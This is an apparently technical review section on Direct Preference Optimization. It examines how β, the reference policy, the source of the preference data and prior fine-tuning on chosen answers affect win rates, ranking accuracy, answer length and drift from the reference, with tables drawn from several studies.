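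The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and two ranking accuracies on held-out pairs. One accuracy is the share of pairs where the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, and the other is the share where it has the higher probability under the policy.

| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: ranked by reward | Mistral: ranked by probability | Tülu 2: win rate | Tülu 2: ranked by reward | Tülu 2: ranked by probability |
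|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.6% | – | 43.5% | 8.5% | – | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best β was 0.01 for the Mistral model and 0.02 for Tülu 2, while both original projects had used 0.1. Halving β from these best values lowered the Mistral model's score by 3.9 points and put Tülu 2's score below that of its SFT model. At 0.005, Tülu 2 no longer produced usable text.

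The settings that fail are easier to identify than the best ones. A win rate near 10% on about 800 instructions has a sampling error of roughly one point, so Tülu 2's results at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 could differ by chance. The Mistral model did equally well at 0.02 and 0.01.

The exact β at which training collapses probably also depends on the other training settings. At β = 0.005 the gradient weights shrink too slowly to hold the policy back, so a lower learning rate or a shorter run might have prevented the collapse, but the sweep kept both fixed. In the Qwen3 grids, which used one epoch and larger batches, a β of 0.01 often did best.

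### The end-of-text token

Liu and colleagues then looked for the tokens behind these changes. For each token in the Mistral model's vocabulary, they averaged the difference between its log-probabilities under the trained and reference models, using the held-out UltraFeedback answers. A difference of −10 means the token became about 22,000 times less probable. Most tokens became less probable. A small group changed far more than the rest, and this group grew as β fell.

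The end-of-text token lost the most probability of any reasonably common token, and it lost more at smaller β. As a result, the models wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were 75% longer than those of its SFT model.

*TD-DPO* (2026) reports the same effect in dialogue about autism interventions. The experiment gave each model a complete example answer and measured the probability of the end-of-text token at the end of the answer and at each later step. This probability was consistently lower after DPO than after SFT. DPO also produced more cases where it stayed below 0.3 at every measured step, a pattern the paper associates with degraded output.

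The DPO loss can't prevent such a concentrated change, because it uses only the sum of the log-probabilities over an answer. A drop of 10 nats in one token counts as much as a drop of 0.033 in each of 300 tokens. A smaller change to the end-of-text token is already enough to affect length. If a model stops with a probability of 20% after each paragraph, it writes five paragraphs on average. Halving that probability doubles the average to ten, yet it shifts the log-probability of stopping by only 0.7 nats. (This example is an illustration, not a measurement.)

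The reference policy restrained the effect somewhat. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the loss and retuned β, the resulting model's answers were about twice as long as the DPO model's. Its probabilities for the end-of-text token were more extreme, but they differed less between chosen and rejected answers.

### Why a low loss can leave the wrong answer ahead

In the sweep, the implicit reward ranked about three quarters of the pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities at β = 0.1 ranked no more than about half correctly. The two measures differ because the implicit reward counts a pair as correct once the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. If the reference margin is negative, the policy margin can exceed it and still be negative.

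Chen and colleagues state that if the reference margin is −c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). The table applies their formula to four reference margins and also gives the gradient weight that remains when the ranking flips.

| Reference margin | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Remaining weight | Loss needed, β = 0.01 | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
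| −4 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| −20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

At β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −50 almost stops contributing long before its ranking flips. At β = 0.01, it still has three quarters of its initial weight when the ranking flips. This explains why the policy's ranking accuracy rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered β.

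To see how often rankings flip in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a human preference dataset from Anthropic. In the Pythia run they present in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly.

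They also tested published chat models, including Zephyr and Tülu 2, and found ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. They then used the formula for the ideal policy margin to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would achieve. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly, while the ideal was between 90% and 100%, depending on β. The ideal is probably too high because of how the calculation handles pairs on which every rater agrees. The formula gives an infinite margin for these pairs, so the calculation replaces the share of raters who agree, which is 1, with a number just below it. This assumes that nearly everyone would agree, which a few raters can't show.

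Yuan and colleagues call the early loss of gradient "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The weight has already dropped to 0.119, but the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. At β = 0.1, a reference margin of −30 and a policy margin of −10 give the same weight, and the rejected answer is about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one.

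They also measured how many pairs this could affect. The best of three reference models based on Llama-3-8B had already been trained with SimPO, but it still gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs. After DPO training at β = 0.01, their SFT model put 55.9% of held-out pairs in the right order.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that policies can get trapped in a region where the loss falls while the ranking stays wrong. The table above suggests that this depends heavily on β. A remaining weight of 0.00005 effectively traps the policy, but a weight of 0.27 does not. The gradient never reverses, so a pair in this region keeps moving in the right direction, however slowly.

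### Does a good policy have to rank every pair correctly?

These papers treat a wrong ranking as a defect because users receive text from the policy, not from its ratio to a reference. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) therefore adds a loss penalty that applies only while the rejected answer is more probable than the chosen one. For long answers, however, it is doubtful that a good policy has to rank every written pair correctly by total probability.

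Length is the most obvious problem, because every additional token lowers an answer's total probability. A 300-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.8 per token has a total of −240, while a 100-token answer with an average of −1 has a total of −100. The longer answer is more probable per token, but its total is 140 nats lower. Chosen answers are usually longer, which probably explains why the SFT models in the sweep ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. When Chen and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length, Zephyr's accuracy on AlpacaFarm rose from 42% to 54%, which is still not much better than chance.

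Length also makes the 45% figure harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues computed it from total log-probabilities, although SimPO trains a model on per-token averages. DPO uses totals, so they are the right quantity for predicting its weights. But they are a poor measure of how often the reference ranks answers wrongly on quality, since some margins are negative only because the chosen answer is longer.

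A second problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings, and wrongly 10% of the time, spread evenly over a hundred. Each correct wording then has a probability of about one in a million, and each wrong one has a probability of one in a thousand. The model therefore ranks every wrong wording above every correct one, even though it usually answers correctly.

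In these experiments, higher ranking accuracy did not always come with better quality. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, ranking by probability was most accurate at β = 0.005, where one model got worse and the other collapsed. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate during a single epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. Both rose at first. As the parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The researchers found a similar pattern when they multiplied the reference margin in the loss by factors from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference had more influence.

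Chen and colleagues say they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that preference data alone can justify only one way to evaluate a generative model, which is a form of win rate. The paper also finds that DPO's objective doesn't correspond to win rate, so its argument doesn't vindicate DPO.

Premature satisfaction is a real fault in tasks where the ranking does matter. If the answers are single words such as "yes" and "no", or if software selects the option with the highest probability, a policy margin of −1 means that the wrong answer ranks first.

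For conversation, the more serious part of the complaint is about the training signal. DPO reduces a pair's weight after a given amount of improvement, whether the reference margin is negative because of a real error or only because of length. A loss without a reference can't distinguish these cases either and keeps a high weight on both, so it would push hard on a pair whose only problem is that the good answer is long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk for HyPO, their modified loss, which ignores negative reference margins. If a pair is mislabeled and the reference correctly gives the rejected answer a higher probability, HyPO strengthens the mistaken signal.

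### A KL constraint or a way of weighting examples?

The derivation of DPO presents the reference as the centre of a KL constraint. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) examines how much of that constraint survives in actual training. Near the start of a run, where the relative margin Δ is small, a Taylor expansion of the DPO loss gives

$$L \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\Delta^2$$

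The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the last term penalises any departure from the reference margin. The ratio of the penalty to the reward is proportional to β, so a smaller β loosens the constraint, as in the theory. The approximation has its minimum at Δ = 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. The real loss has no such minimum, but its gradient weight has fallen to 0.119 at that value of Δ.

A KL penalty has the same gradient as a squared penalty of this kind, except that the KL penalty applies to answers the policy generates during training. DPO's penalty applies to the answers in the dataset and restrains other answers only indirectly.

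*Generalized Preference Optimization* tracked the KL divergence and the penalty on a summarisation task, mainly with a squared loss. The two rose together when β was large, but were less correlated when β was small and the policy moved far from the reference. Even where they were well correlated, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30 while the penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3. The paper takes this as a sign that small changes in the penalty can cause large changes in the divergence, though both grew a hundredfold. The ordinary DPO loss behaved similarly but was slightly less stable than most of the alternatives.

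Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, added the missing part, a KL penalty on the policy's own answers. They trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three seeds each. (Their method is also called HyPO but is unrelated to the one by Yuan and colleagues.)

| Model | KL, DPO | KL, with added penalty | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, with added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
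| 1.4B | 44.9 | 27.1 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| 2.8B | 69.0 | 49.0 | 44.4% | 50.5% |

The extra penalty reduced the divergence by 40% and 29%, so DPO alone had allowed considerable drift from the reference policy. A larger β in ordinary DPO might have achieved part of this reduction. But Kruzhilov's runs also suggest that the DPO loss controls the divergence only loosely, since two models with nearly equal validation losses differed threefold in KL divergence.

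Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, doubts that the KL interpretation explains much at all. Cho replaces the logistic loss with a simpler hinge loss and gives the reference margin its own coefficient γ:

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma \times \text{reference margin} - \beta \times \text{policy margin}\big)$$

When γ equals β, as in DPO, this loss reaches zero once the policy margin matches the reference margin. The policy can therefore keep ranking a pair wrongly if the reference does, but it has to keep the full reference margin on pairs that the reference ranks correctly. If γ is much larger than β, nearly all learning comes from pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Cho calls this a "weird way to regularize" and suspects that DPO succeeds because of luck, randomness and tuning, including early stopping.

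Part of this argument depends on the hinge loss, which is zero on every pair when the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the policy learns nothing. Cho suggests that real DPO also learns very little, but its logistic loss gives every pair a starting weight of 0.5. Correctly ranked pairs also get no extra weight at the start, because the initial weight is σ((γ − β) × reference margin), which is 0.5 for every pair when γ equals β. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, it would be 0.73 for a reference margin of +10 and 0.27 for −10.

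Cho's point about scale holds for either loss. Squaring a reference model's probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 doubles every margin without changing any ranking, so DPO would assign different weights under the two references. A separate γ could correct for this.

The KL and weighting views describe the same equation. They agree while the policy is near the reference, because the falling weights act much like a penalty on movement. Further away, the weighting description remains exact, but the KL constraint becomes unreliable. Which view we adopt affects which model to use as the reference. A reference that serves as a constraint should be a model worth staying close to, whereas one that mainly assigns weights can be any model whose margins identify useful pairs, including one already trained on the same data, as in Pan and colleagues' work.

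## Using the SFT model or the source of the data as the reference

The answers in a preference dataset come from a data-generating policy, which may be the SFT model, another model or a mixture of many. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which policy generated them, but the policy still matters because it determines which answers receive preference labels.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Training starts from | Reference | Author of the pairs |
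|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | SFT model | SFT model | SFT model |
| Outside data | SFT model | SFT model | other models or people |
| Chosen-first | SFT model, fine-tuned further on the chosen answers | the same fine-tuned model | usually other models or people |
| Author as reference | some other model | the data's author | the reference |

In the original DPO paper's standard setup, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt, people judge them, and training starts from the reference model. For public datasets, the paper recommends using the SFT model that wrote the answers as the reference or, if that model isn't available, a model fine-tuned on the chosen answers. According to the paper, this fine-tuning reduces the mismatch between the model that wrote the answers and the reference that DPO uses.

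Not all of the paper's experiments followed the standard case. In the film-review task, the SFT model wrote the answers. In the Reddit task, a different SFT model with similar training wrote the summaries. In the dialogue task, a large unknown model wrote the answers, so the team first fine-tuned a language model on the chosen ones.

### What the pairs leave open

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let β be 1, and let A's true reward be ln 2 higher than B's, so that A wins two thirds of the comparisons between them. The dataset contains many of these comparisons but none with C. The DPO loss is then lowest when

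$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{0.5}{0.3} \times e^{\ln 2} \approx 3.33$$

and it places no condition on C. The table compares the reference with two policies that satisfy this equation.

| | A | B | C | Loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Cautious policy | 0.615 | 0.185 | 0.2 | 0.637 | 0.04 |
| Runaway policy | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.9 | 0.637 | 1.15 |

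The two trained policies fit the data equally well, although one answers C nine times out of ten. The right probability for C depends on its reward, which can't be inferred from the data. If C is as good as B, the ideal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133. If C is as good as A, the probabilities are 0.588, 0.176 and 0.235. The policy that usually answers C would be ideal only if C's reward were about 3.4 higher than A's.

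Comparing C with either of the other answers would resolve the question. If the SFT model writes both answers in each pair independently, 36% of pairs include C at least once. If the pairs come from a model that never writes C, more data from that model won't provide these comparisons.

This property of a dataset is called coverage. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, with a reference that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of 0. If the data contains only one comparison, between the first two answers, a policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its ideal policy gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference. They conclude that every policy RLHF can reach minimises the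 DPO loss, but not the other way round.

The example proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained a small network on 8 prompts with 8 possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reinforcement-learning method PPO kept the probabilities of such answers low.

Song and colleagues object that earlier counterexamples rely on one-sided verdicts and on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Their own version assumes bounded rewards and an implicit reward that is accurate, on average, for answers the reference writes. Even so, if the reference never writes some answer, DPO can return a policy with an infinite KL divergence from it. To rule this out, they require a finite constant C such that

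$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every answer } y$$

If no policy gives an answer more than C times the probability that the reference gives it, and the average squared error of the implicit reward is ε, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. RLHF needs the limit C only for policies near the reference, because its penalty applies to the answers the policy generates. This analysis assumes that the reference also generated the data. If the data came from another source, coverage presumably depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to that source's.

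The guarantee is very weak for real language models. Their probabilities are never zero, so C is finite, but an answer with a log-probability of −250 makes C at least e²⁵⁰. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for RLHF can also be enormous. The theory is more useful for identifying the problem, which is that DPO doesn't directly constrain answers outside the data.

A chat experiment in the same paper supports this diagnosis. The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% but lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75. With a KL penalty on the policy's own answers, the win rate was 30.7% and the MT-Bench score was 8.09. Both runs trained only the last four layers.

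Where an ordinary run ends up depends on how training one answer affects the others. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the data can't contain it. In the artificial model that Yan and colleagues built, however, such answers gained probability late in training. The theorem can hold only if each answer's probability can change without affecting those of uncovered answers, and this isn't quite true even in very simple models. If A, B and C each have one adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, gradient descent from the reference ends at 0.632, 0.190 and 0.179. C loses a little probability because A gains more than B loses. (This calculation is not in either paper.)

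In a language model all answers share the same parameters, so the probabilities of answers missing from the data can rise or fall much further. This can be useful, since one or two pairs per prompt cannot cover all good answers. Song and colleagues show with a linear model that DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best answer even when it is missing from the data. The same process can also raise the probability of bad answers, as in the displacement experiments by Razin and colleagues.

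### Do gradients vanish on answers the reference would never write?

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, makes a different argument against outside data. It argues that DPO can't learn from a chosen answer that the reference would practically never write. According to the paper, the answer's implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) goes to infinity as the reference probability approaches zero. The gradient weight then goes to zero, so the most informative pairs contribute nothing.

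This argument is wrong at the start of an ordinary run. It relies on the policy's probability staying fixed while the reference probability shrinks, but the two start out equal, so every pair has a weight of 1/2, however improbable its answers are.

Improbable answers tend to produce larger gradients. Raising the score of a token with probability p raises its log-probability at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. A high learning rate may therefore be riskier with outside data, to which the model tends to assign lower probability.

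The argument is right that DPO won't make a very unlikely chosen answer likely. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −900. After training raises it to −890 and lowers the rejected answer's by 10, the weight at β = 0.1 has dropped to 0.119, yet the model will still never write the chosen answer. The ideal policy has the same limit, because a reward advantage of 1 at β = 0.1 adds only 10 nats. DPO can still learn from such a pair and change how the model writes in general.

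The argument can apply from the first step if the policy and the reference differ. A model fine-tuned on the chosen answers may give one of them a log-probability of −300, where the original SFT model gives −400. If the original model remains the reference and the rejected answer's log-probability hasn't changed, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient at β = 0.1 is about 0.00005. When DPO follows fine-tuning on the chosen answers, the fine-tuned model is therefore usually both the starting policy and the reference.

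Zhang and colleagues avoid outside data by using the reference model to generate both answers. It generates the chosen answer from the image and an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and the rejected answer from the image with that region partly erased. They also discard pairs whose reference margin is outside a set range.

### Own answers or better ones

Most experiments on this subject keep the SFT model as the reference and change only the data. Pairs generated by the SFT model are called on-policy, and pairs from other sources are called off-policy. Strictly speaking, the SFT model's pairs are on-policy only at the first training step, because the policy changes after that.

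A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to interpret these experiments. Suppose the chosen answers follow a distribution π_c and the rejected ones, independently, a distribution π_r. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO raises the probability of whatever is more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones, whether or not it makes an answer better. If an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, DPO multiplies its odds by 2 at β = 1 and by about 1,000 at β = 0.1. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, much of the difference between the two sets may come from the models' styles. A single model's style largely cancels out if it writes both sets.

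This is relevant to the mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which training on the model's own pairs worked best. They had the model write eight solutions to each problem and used GPT-4 to pick the best and worst, which gave 5,826 pairs. For the outside pairs, they used the dataset's solutions as the chosen answers and solutions by a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as the rejected ones.

They also tested mixed pairs. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 32.9% of solutions got full marks when only the chosen answers came from outside and 28.3% when only the rejected ones did, compared with 32.2% for the untrained model. The 33-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% and 44.5% with mixed pairs, 46.6% with pairs written entirely by others, and 47.5% with pairs it wrote itself.

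Only the pairs generated by the model in training had both answers from the same source. Their advantage could therefore come from the shared source rather than from that source being the model in training. Generating both answers with a single outside model would test this.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on a model's own answers with DPO on answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model. Qwen and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had received only SFT each wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM selected the best and worst of each five. Training the Mistral model on the Qwen pairs gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than training it on its own pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had much more post-training, the model's own pairs worked better.

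Wang and colleagues measure how typical an answer is of a model by comparing the probability of each token with the average probability of tokens the model would sample at that point. The model's own answers usually score above 0.9 and outside answers below 0.6. As a compromise, they have a stronger model write the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens and the model in training write the rest. This raised the reward of the finished answer while keeping most of the text typical of the model in training.

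Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either the model's own pairs or pairs from UltraFeedback in each round. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr's SFT model, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
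| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| outside | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| own | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| outside | outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| outside | own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| own | outside | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| own | own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 did better with its own pairs in every comparison. Zephyr's SFT model did better with outside pairs in the first round, but its best result by far came from training on outside pairs and then on its own. The Phi-2 results differ by little more than the sampling error on 805 instructions.

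Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model first needs diverse answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. A simpler explanation, which fits the table about as well, is that the outside answers were probably better than what Zephyr's SFT model could write at first, and that a round of training on them improved its own answers enough to be useful. Length may also have contributed. Training on the outside pairs made this model's answers 2.3 times as long, compared with 1.6 times for its own pairs, and the length correction may not remove the whole effect.

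In other experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. So whether outside data help seems to depend mainly on how much better the outside chosen answers are than the model's own.

But a model's own data aren't always enough. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. Its pass rate dropped from 15.2% to zero, and it wrote a lot of meaningless code. Repeated DPO on programs the model wrote itself reached only 3.2%, while PPO reached 22.4%. Meaningless output is also typical of a learning rate that is too high or a β that is too low, so the settings may have contributed as much as the data.

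### Fine-tuning on the chosen answers first

If an outside model wrote the data, fine-tuning on the chosen answers moves both the starting point and the reference towards them. In the example with three answers, A is the chosen answer in two thirds of the pairs and B in one third. Fine-tuning until convergence therefore gives A a probability of 0.667 and B 0.333, with almost nothing left for C. DPO then doubles the odds of A over B, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. The policy is now very unlikely to shift much probability to C, but this also makes C hard to recover if it was a good answer.

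The example also shows a gap in the original paper's reasoning. The paper aims to approximate the unavailable source of the data, but that source produced the rejected answers too, so approximating it would require training on both. Fine-tuning only on the chosen answers already teaches the model part of the preference, and DPO then adds the preference again. As a result, the final odds are 4 to 1, compared with 3.33 to 1 under the original reference.

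Xu and colleagues tested the arrangement on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the general instruction dataset Alpaca. DPO from this model produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, up from 41.6%. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Helpfulness also improved, from −4.19 to −1.62 on a scale where the published model Beaver scores 0.

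They attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data. But fine-tuning on safe answers should also make a model safer by itself, and the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Elsewhere the paper lists a Llama 2 SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%, which may be the fine-tuned model before DPO. If it is, 10.5 of the 16.4 points came before DPO.

In another test, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers and a learned reward model labelled them. One round of DPO on these pairs raised the safety rate to 86.7% but lowered helpfulness to −3.22. This test changed the source of both the answers and the labels, so the result can't be attributed to the source of the answers alone.

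Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) ran the largest comparison in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Air, whose answers come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They either kept the datasets' answers or had the starting model write six new ones per prompt. They ranked the new answers with ArmoRM and used either the best and worst of the six or a random pair. They call the model's own pairs "off-policy", though the term in most other papers would be "on-policy". They ran each version with and without first fine-tuning the model for one epoch on the dataset's chosen answers.

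For each version, they tried three learning rates and three values of β, and used validation prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The table shows the average reward ArmoRM assigned on separate test prompts.

| First step | Pairs for DPO | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no DPO | 0.1519 | 0.1598 | 0.1293 | 0.1349 |
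| none | outside | 0.1903 | 0.1783 | 0.1452 | 0.1381 |
| none | own, best and worst | 0.1761 | 0.1820 | 0.1491 | 0.1484 |
| none | own, random | 0.1804 | 0.1810 | 0.1485 | 0.1458 |
| chosen answers | no DPO | 0.1649 | 0.1633 | 0.1219 | 0.1258 |
| chosen answers | outside | 0.1943 | 0.1901 | 0.1443 | 0.1417 |
| chosen answers | own, best and worst | 0.1904 | 0.1891 | 0.1452 | 0.1480 |
| chosen answers | own, random | 0.1907 | 0.1883 | 0.1436 | 0.1454 |

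Fine-tuning on the chosen answers improved the final result in all six comparisons on Magpie-Air but lowered it in five of six on UltraFeedback. This may be because Magpie-Air's chosen answers improved both models even without DPO, while UltraFeedback's made both worse.

The rows with the model's own pairs are the most informative because the model being trained generates the data, so there is no mismatch for the first step to remove. On Magpie-Air, the first step still raised the reward by 0.007 to 0.014. Most of its benefit there must come from imitating better answers, which gives DPO a better starting model and better pairs to train on.

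Results on UltraFeedback give the mismatch explanation some support. Fine-tuning lowered the Mistral model's reward by 0.009, but DPO on outside pairs then reached a reward 0.004 higher than it did without fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning hadn't improved the model's answers, it probably helped by bringing the model closer to the data. The Llama model didn't benefit in the same way.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because the researchers trained each setting only once, although they sampled answers three times. ArmoRM was used both to rank the models' own pairs and to score the results, which may favour training on the models' own data.

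The best learning rate also changed with the source of the data. For the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, it was 1 × 10⁻⁷ with outside pairs and 1 × 10⁻⁶ with pairs made from the best and worst of the model's own responses. For the Llama model, it was lower with the model's own responses, at 3 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 1 × 10⁻⁶ for outside pairs. Comparing data sources at a single learning rate can therefore favour whichever source suits that rate.

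Which answers work better may also depend on β. With their own loss, which fits a target reward for each answer separately, Matrenok and colleagues found that the Llama model did better with its own answers at β = 0.1 and with Magpie-Air's at β = 0.003. A larger β pulls the model more strongly towards the reference, which makes it harder to adopt another model's way of writing. The same might therefore apply to DPO, but they didn't report this comparison for it.

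The fine-tuned model is worth testing before starting DPO. If fine-tuning on the chosen answers has improved the model, the fine-tuned model is a good starting point and reference. If it has made the model worse, as with UltraFeedback here, having the SFT model write its own pairs is probably better.

### Changing only the reference

None of these experiments changes the reference alone. The comparisons between the model's own data and outside data keep the reference fixed, while fine-tuning on the chosen answers changes both the reference and the starting model. When the fine-tuned model then generates its own pairs, the data change too.

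A clean test would use one set of outside pairs and four runs, which combine two starting models with two references.

| | Reference: SFT model | Reference: fine-tuned on the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Start: SFT model** | outside data | not tested |
| **Start: fine-tuned on the chosen answers** | not tested | chosen-first |

If the two runs in each row gave similar results, the benefit of fine-tuning first would come from the better starting model. If the two runs in each column gave similar results, the benefit would come from the reference. Each run would need its own sweep over the learning rate and β, because the preference pairs start with unequal weights in the two untested cases.

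The case for using the model that generated the data as the reference is also mostly theoretical. That model assigns reasonable probability to the kinds of answers that were labeled, so a policy that stays close to it also stays where the data are informative. But the DPO loss keeps the policy close only indirectly, and the model that generated the data may be worse than the SFT model, in which case staying close to it hurts the policy.

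Using the source of the data as the reference can also be impractical. DPO needs the reference's log-probability for every answer, but closed models such as GPT-4 wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback, and their log-probabilities generally aren't available. A model fine-tuned on the dataset's answers can stand in for them, but this again raises the question of whether to include the rejected answers. *Pre-DPO* replaces the reference with a stronger model, which doesn't test the same thing because that model didn't write the data.

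## Stronger, updated and absent reference policies

Since the reference policy supplies DPO with one number per pair, replacing the reference means replacing that number. If m stands for it, the loss on a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\text{policy margin} - m)\big)$$

and the gradient weight is 1/2 when the policy margin equals m. The table lists the main choices.

| Reference | m |
|---|---|
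| Frozen SFT model (ordinary DPO) | margin under the SFT model |
| A stronger model | margin under that model |
| A copy of the policy, updated during training | margin under the latest copy |
| None | zero or a fixed constant |
| SFT model, ignored where it ranks a pair wrongly | margin under the SFT model or zero, whichever is larger |

Win rates in this section are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval unless the text says otherwise.

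### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues repeated their β sweep with two stronger chat models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55% win rate) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40%). They again trained the Mistral and Tülu 2 SFT models, which started at 7.6% and 8.5%.

| β | Mistral, own reference | Mistral, Mistral Instruct | Mistral, Llama 3 | Tülu 2, own reference | Tülu 2, Mistral Instruct | Tülu 2, Llama 3 |
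|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.7% | 13.3% | – | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| 1 | – | 20.3% | 9.6% | – | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 19.6% | 11.0% | 9.4% | degenerate | 10.3% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 7.9% | degenerate | 9.2% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 15.3% | 11.7% | degenerate | degenerate | 3.3% |

With the stronger Mistral as the reference, the Mistral model's best result rose from 16.25% to 20.25%, and the best β rose from 0.01 to 1. With Llama 3 as the reference, the Mistral model reached only 15.37%, although Llama 3 is by far the better chat model.

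The 20.25% is slightly below the reference's own 20.55%, so the run produced a model about as good as a model of the same size that was already public. This looks like distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

The loss at a high β supports this reading. When β is large, the gradient weight is close to 1 while the policy margin is below the reference margin and close to 0 once it is above. Training then mostly copies the reference's margins. With its own reference at β = 1, a pair would lose most of its weight after a relative gain of 2 nats. With another model as reference, the policy may first have to close a gap of tens of nats, so a high β doesn't stop training at once. (This explanation is an inference from the formula.)

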